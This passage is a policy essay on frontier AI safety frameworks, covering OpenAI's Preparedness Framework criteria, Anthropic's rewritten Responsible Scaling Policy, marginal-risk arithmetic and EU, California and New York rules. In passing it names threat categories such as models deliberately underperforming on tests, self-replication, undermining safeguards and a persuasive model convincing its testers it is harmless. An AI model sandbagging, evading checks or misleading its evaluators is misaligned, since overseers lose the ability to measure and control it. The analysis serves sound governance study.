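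The original list also gave some protection against unnamed dangers. OpenAI had chosen its four categories (cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy) as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. For example, a model that stole money and hired people to sabotage a power grid would need to hack, persuade or act without supervision, so tests of those abilities might give a warning even if nobody had foreseen the plot.

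It is unclear who does this work now. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Forecasts as a source of lead time

The Preparedness team also had to forecast risks, because some safeguards, such as stronger security, take a long time to build. To do so, it would study how dangerous abilities grew as models became larger.

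A forecast alone could trigger action. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical examples, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model. They recalculate and find that cybersecurity risk will probably become Critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. The company then stops training that model until it has safeguards that would bring the risk back down to High.

Acting on a forecast is much closer to principle 19 than waiting for a test result, because the company acts before any model has the ability. It depends on the forecast being right and early. When an actual case arose with Astra in August 2026, OpenAI acted on test results and mentioned no earlier forecast. The 2025 framework still allows forecasts to trigger precautions, including for models that OpenAI expects to become Critical.

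### The five criteria and the research categories

The table lists the five criteria OpenAI has used since April 2025 to decide which capabilities to track closely, with an invented example of something each would exclude.

| Criterion | What it requires | Something it would exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | An identifiable route from the capability to severe harm | A vague fear that a model might do something terrible |
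| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | A skill that nobody knows how to test |
| Severe | A plausible threat model with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A fraud that costs $50 million |
| Net new | Harm that people could not cause at that scale or cost, or with those attackers, using 2021 tools and no frontier AI | An attack that was already just as easy |
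| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can prevent once it is under way | Slow damage that a government could reverse |

OpenAI puts some dangers that do not meet these criteria into five research categories: acting alone over long periods, deliberately doing badly in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to publish summaries where feasible.

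Some research categories can still affect decisions. For example, if a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI may use a cautious upper estimate of its ability instead of the test score. But research categories have no capability thresholds of their own, so a model cannot trigger safeguards just by becoming better at replicating itself.

The criteria help a company with limited staff focus on the worst dangers. The requirement that a danger be measurable is the hardest to justify, because it depends on what testers can do, not on the size of the danger. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list partly because nobody can fully study them outside classified settings. That is a good reason to ask a government for help, as OpenAI planned to do, but it doesn't make a nuclear attack less harmful or less likely.

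### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the new framework covered only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". In 2023 OpenAI had treated unknown unknowns as a threat in their own right, but under the new framework it would make revisions once they became known, which he considered a completely different approach. He thought defending only against moves one can describe in detail was bound to fail, especially against a model that can act alone and may think of moves its developers haven't.

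Persuasion was his main example. OpenAI had removed it from the framework, and the only technical ground he could find for this was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted that a company has less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can deal with it after it starts. But a sufficiently persuasive model could make a seemingly reversible harm irreversible by convincing people not to stop it. It might even convince its testers that it wasn't very persuasive.

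OpenAI could reply that nobody can write a test for a danger they can't describe, or know when they have enough protection against it. The sample scorecard in its own 2023 framework shows this difficulty. It rated unknown unknowns Low both before and after safeguards, though it is hard to see what evidence could support such a rating. Monitoring, protection against theft and gradual release also reduce many harms that nobody has named, and OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically.

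This is a good reason to leave unknown dangers out of the thresholds, but not to give up an organised search for them. A hospital can't stock a drug for an undiscovered disease, but it can require doctors to report unusual cases. The 2023 process did something similar with a monthly report from a particular team, which took few resources compared with most safeguards.

### Dangers that companies took off their lists

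The table shows the main dangers that OpenAI and Anthropic have removed or downgraded.

| Company | Danger | Change | Reason in the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Persuasion | Removed in April 2025 | Does not fit the criteria; many of the problems need solutions across society |
| OpenAI | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category from April 2025 | Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and physical barriers are high |
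| OpenAI | Self-replication and long-range autonomy | Research categories from April 2025 | Threat models are not mature enough |
| Anthropic | Self-replication | Prompt for further tests from October 2024 | The level tested did not require ASL-3 |
| Anthropic | Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold in the July 2026 version | None |

Anthropic never set a threshold for persuasion, which it thought in 2025 was not yet understood well enough. That year it also put cyberattacks under "ongoing assessment", planning to decide the threshold later, but its July 2026 policy still has no threshold for them.

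Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves, but the company left it out of the next version. All three companies have therefore downgraded self-replication, one of the two abilities that principle 22 named in 2017. Mowshowitz thought this was a mistake, and in April 2025 cited RepliBench, a new set of tests, as evidence that models were close to being able to self-replicate.

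Google DeepMind went the opposite way on persuasion, adding a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The two companies had access to much the same research and made their decisions within six months of each other. This suggests that the choice of categories depends heavily on each company's criteria, and that a danger's absence from one list is weak evidence that the danger is small.

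### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to plan for capabilities beyond the present level. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

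Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company must set measurable risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must base the tiers on capabilities, though it may add other measures such as estimates of risk. Each danger must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must also outline the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached.

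Under the Code, a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define another. Anthropic dropped a similar promise a few months before it signed the Code. The Code doesn't fix the distance between tiers, so a company could place the next one just above its latest model, provided it could justify the choice to the Commission's AI Office.

The Code also covers dangers that nobody has identified yet. Companies must look for systemic risks beyond the four it names and run open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. Because manipulation is one of the four, OpenAI must assess it in Europe even though its Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion.

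California's SB 53 mainly requires public disclosure from developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage the risks of using models internally. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

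The law allows several tiers of threshold but doesn't require one above the present level of capability. It also limits its definition of catastrophic risk to certain kinds of incident, so it doesn't require companies to look for others. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully drop a promise like Anthropic's, as long as it explained why.

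New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, requires companies to publish a similar framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

| Rule | Must a company define a tier it has not reached? | Must it look for dangers not on the list? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for the four listed dangers | Yes | Voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties with fines since August 2026 |
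| California SB 53 | No | No | In force since January 2026; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These duties don't necessarily apply to the companies' best-known policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and Anthropic deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to deal with such laws. Anyone who wants to know whether a company has bound itself to plan for more capable models has to read both its policy and its compliance document.

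## Whether safeguards still match the risk when they are costly or rivals do less

A company may plan safeguards for a more capable model and then find that they cost too much, or that a rival has released a similar model without them. Principle 21 ties mitigation to the expected impact of the risk and makes no allowance for cost or for what other developers do.

The companies openly consider cost in their frameworks. Google DeepMind considers how much security would slow innovation, and Anthropic promises to copy a rival's better safeguard only if it can do so at similar or lower cost. Other industries also weigh cost when they require risks to be only "as low as reasonably practicable". It is harder to judge whether safeguards still match the risk when rivals do less, because that depends on whose risk the safeguards are supposed to match.

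### Five developers at 1% each

Marginal risk is the risk one developer's model adds to that already posed by other available models. Suppose five developers each release a model that creates an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If any one developer withdraws its model, about 3.9% remains, so each can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the others.

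Suppose people will accept a chance of at most 1%. The table shows what "commensurate" requires when each developer applies that limit to its own share and when developers apply it to the total.

| What developers compare with the limit | Risk they find | Cut that each must make | Total risk afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their own share | 1% | None | About 4.9% |
| The total | About 4.9% | About four-fifths of its share | About 1% |

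No developer can meet the stricter standard alone, since a 3.9% risk would remain even if it shut down. But its own share of the risk can justify a great deal of work even when that share looks small beside the total. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a 1% chance of it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, whatever the other four companies do.

Marginal risk is more misleading when the models could all help with the same attack. Suppose all five could give the same attacker the same help, and the attack has a 5% chance of happening as long as at least one of them is available without filters. Withdrawing one model doesn't reduce that chance, because the attacker will use another. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the total risk is 5% and the five companies could eliminate it by acting together.

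### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, omits that language.

In the new version of its policy, Anthropic set out the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and separately made more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Some of those recommendations had been its own commitments under the old policy. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, so the change affected what it would do about more dangerous models.

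The old commitment already allowed an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

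Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the rewrite for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because it would then keep the weaker safeguards, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the strong ones.

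In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't replace the commitment.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic gave its reasons in the new policy and in an announcement published the same day. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, and what matters to society is the total.
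2. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe.
5. One company may be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models need, and governments have been slow to help.
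6. A company should therefore promise on its own only what it can achieve on its own, and should press for the rest across the industry.

Whether a pause leaves the world less safe depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer adds 0.5 percentage points of risk and four rivals add one point each. If the careful developer pauses, its 0.5 points disappear, but its customers and researchers may move to the rivals. If each rival's risk then rises by 0.2 points, the pause adds 0.8 points, more than it removed. Total risk falls only if the rise is less than 0.125 points per rival.

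Anthropic gave no such estimate and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The argument is probably stronger against a pause of several years than against a short one. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released its most capable model in September.

Anthropic cited RAND's highest security level, SL5, to show that some safeguards are out of reach. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. RAND called it "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. But Anthropic's own recommendations for the most dangerous models in its table call for roughly SL4, one level lower, and RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 is impossible.

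Holden Karnofsky (2026) made this point more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He led the rewrite at Anthropic and had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, but he was writing in a personal capacity. He said the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. The obstacle is therefore partly technical and partly that the company would fall behind its rivals.

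The argument departs from principle 21 here. A model's expected impact stays the same even if the company building it can't afford the safeguards and still compete. The company has a reason not to act alone, but someone still needs to provide the same mitigation.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic made three promises that apply only when its rivals are in a particular position. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

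| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments for safety | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
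| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has since met its research threshold, so its promises about highly capable models may soon matter. But neither promise covers the situation in the collective-action argument, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A single careless rival releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Anthropic did write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

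Karnofsky accepted that these promises were limited. He described them as a signal of intentions and expected their benefits and drawbacks to be fairly small. A company knows little about its rivals' safeguards and even less about the models they use only internally. He thought a promise to pause unless rivals could prove they were being careful might commit Anthropic to a large sacrifice that nobody believed was a good idea.

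### Whether benefits justify the remaining risk

Anthropic relies on its Risk Reports instead of the implied pause, and it must explain in them whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk.

If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

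These rules would require each company to publish the total risk as well as its own share. That would make it harder for five companies to hide a combined 5% risk behind five small shares, but it would not require any of them to reduce the risk.

The test of benefits has a different weakness. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 100 and leaves a risk worth 20, and a safeguard costing 1 would remove 15 of that risk. The model passes the test without the safeguard, since 100 is more than 20. Under "as low as reasonably practicable", the company would have to add the safeguard. Principle 21 is closer to that rule, because it concerns how much effort goes into reducing a risk and doesn't mention benefits.

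Some of the benefits are also hard to weigh against the risks of a particular model. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic discussed the benefits of operating as a frontier company, including making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. A company could claim those benefits for almost any model that kept it at the frontier, however dangerous the model was.

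In the second report, of 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic did not plan to release its most capable internal model, which it called Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly. According to a news story carried by Webull, it still judged that the benefits of its current models outweighed the risks, but said that this could change as its models became more capable.

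The report also revealed a gap in the safeguards that Anthropic had promised to maintain whatever its rivals did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months from May 2025. The disclosure is evidence that the reports can bring out embarrassing facts, and the gap shows that a company can fail to apply a safeguard for reasons unrelated to competition.

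Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind after reading this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), he welcomed how much alarming information Anthropic had disclosed without being obliged to, and approved of the company's report covering both absolute and marginal risk.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it.

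OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on these conditions:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

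The clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has acted. Unlike a general appeal to competition, it also has conditions that outsiders could partly check.

However, the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. In the example where five models share a danger, a single unfiltered model already gives the attacker everything he needs, so the other four companies could remove most of their filters without increasing the risk. If the careless company later repaired its model, the danger would remain because the others had lowered their protection. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the careless rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's own safeguards. If the rival's filters block 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 99%, this promise alone would let OpenAI fall to 51%.

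Competitors also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't use the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release decision, and OpenAI did not commit to publicly acknowledging this part of the assessment.

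### Whether the old commitment was binding

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold the company to the thresholds. He called the change a "meaningful breaking of a promise". He knew that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, but he remembered employees dismissing people who predicted that the company would use that right to escape a pause.

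One of those employees, Evan Hubinger, answered that he had only said the policy made clear where the lines were, never that they could not move. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing under a condition if it can change that condition at any time.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026, Mowshowitz agreed with Habryka. He thought Anthropic was right to announce the change early rather than quietly break the commitment later, but that it had still broken promises people had relied on. He also rejected the defence that the old policy's exit clause had made every commitment conditional, because that clause let Anthropic follow a careless rival past a threshold, whereas the new policy lets it cross first. He feared that citing competitors would become "a basically universal excuse".

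Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

The old policy's text supports Karnofsky on the narrow point, since the policy could be revised and had an exit. On the broader question, I think the critics have the better case. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment, and its staff defended it as one while other people were deciding whether to call for a pause.

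The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, contains a requirement similar to the old wording. Another commenter pointed out that under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company makes that determination itself, but it can't cite the Responsible Scaling Policy as a reason to skip it.

### Karnofsky's defence and the GovAI assessment

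Karnofsky also wanted the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", though not because he valued profits for their own sake. He thought expensive rules with modest benefits would divert safety staff from more important work, encourage people to follow the letter of a rule rather than its purpose, and turn others against safety policies altogether.

His evidence came from inside the company, where the ASL-3 rules had set a hard but achievable goal. He believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without them. The goals for higher levels were so far out of reach that staff had little idea where to start. They could gamble on solutions that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the deadline was far away.

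This argument is persuasive about how to motivate engineers but less so about how much risk to accept, because safety may require a goal that can't be achieved in the time available. Karnofsky recognised this and kept the demanding standards as recommendations for the industry. He also agreed that the world "can't leave this up to the companies".

He also did not think that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade others to follow. He wrote that some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity, and that without clear evidence of danger Anthropic would look alarmist. He could imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but did not think he could define them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

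Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern was that Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the commitment to pause. Breaking that commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, and keeping it would have been a credible warning. They doubted that a Risk Report would have the same effect if it admitted a high risk and justified deployment anyway. They were less worried than some critics because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

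They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable to Risk Reports. They argued that if Anthropic believed only collective action would work, it should be campaigning harder for regulation. They also argued that it could have made promises that demanded little of it and did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

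On the other side, they valued the information about models that Anthropic uses only internally, and its decision to keep its existing safeguards. They also thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not carry out. That reasoning is sound if Anthropic would have broken the promise, but if there was some chance that it would have kept it, dropping the promise gave up that chance.

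### The temptation not to declare a threshold crossed

One of Karnofsky's arguments for the change was that strict consequences can distort the judgments that trigger them. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of its higher thresholds, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. That would have greatly damaged the company and, in his view, done little good for the public. He described feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

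Such pressure has the most effect where the evidence is weakest. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Nothing suggests that the 16 were dishonest, but their employer had a great deal to lose if they said the model had crossed the threshold.

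In November 2026, Anthropic declared the new research threshold crossed, nine months after it had removed the implied pause. This fits Karnofsky's argument but supports it only weakly, because in those nine months Anthropic's models had also improved and it had revised the definition of the threshold.

Even if the argument is right, softer consequences are not always better. Suppose a strict policy removes 90% of the risk whenever a company admits that a model is dangerous, but the company admits it only half the time. On average, the policy removes 45% of the risk. A softer policy under which the company always tells the truth must remove at least 45% to do as well. A policy that only requires the company to publish a report after an honest declaration may remove far less than that.

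Another remedy is to keep the consequences of crossing a threshold but have someone other than the developer decide whether it has been crossed. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, though it did not request one for the August report.
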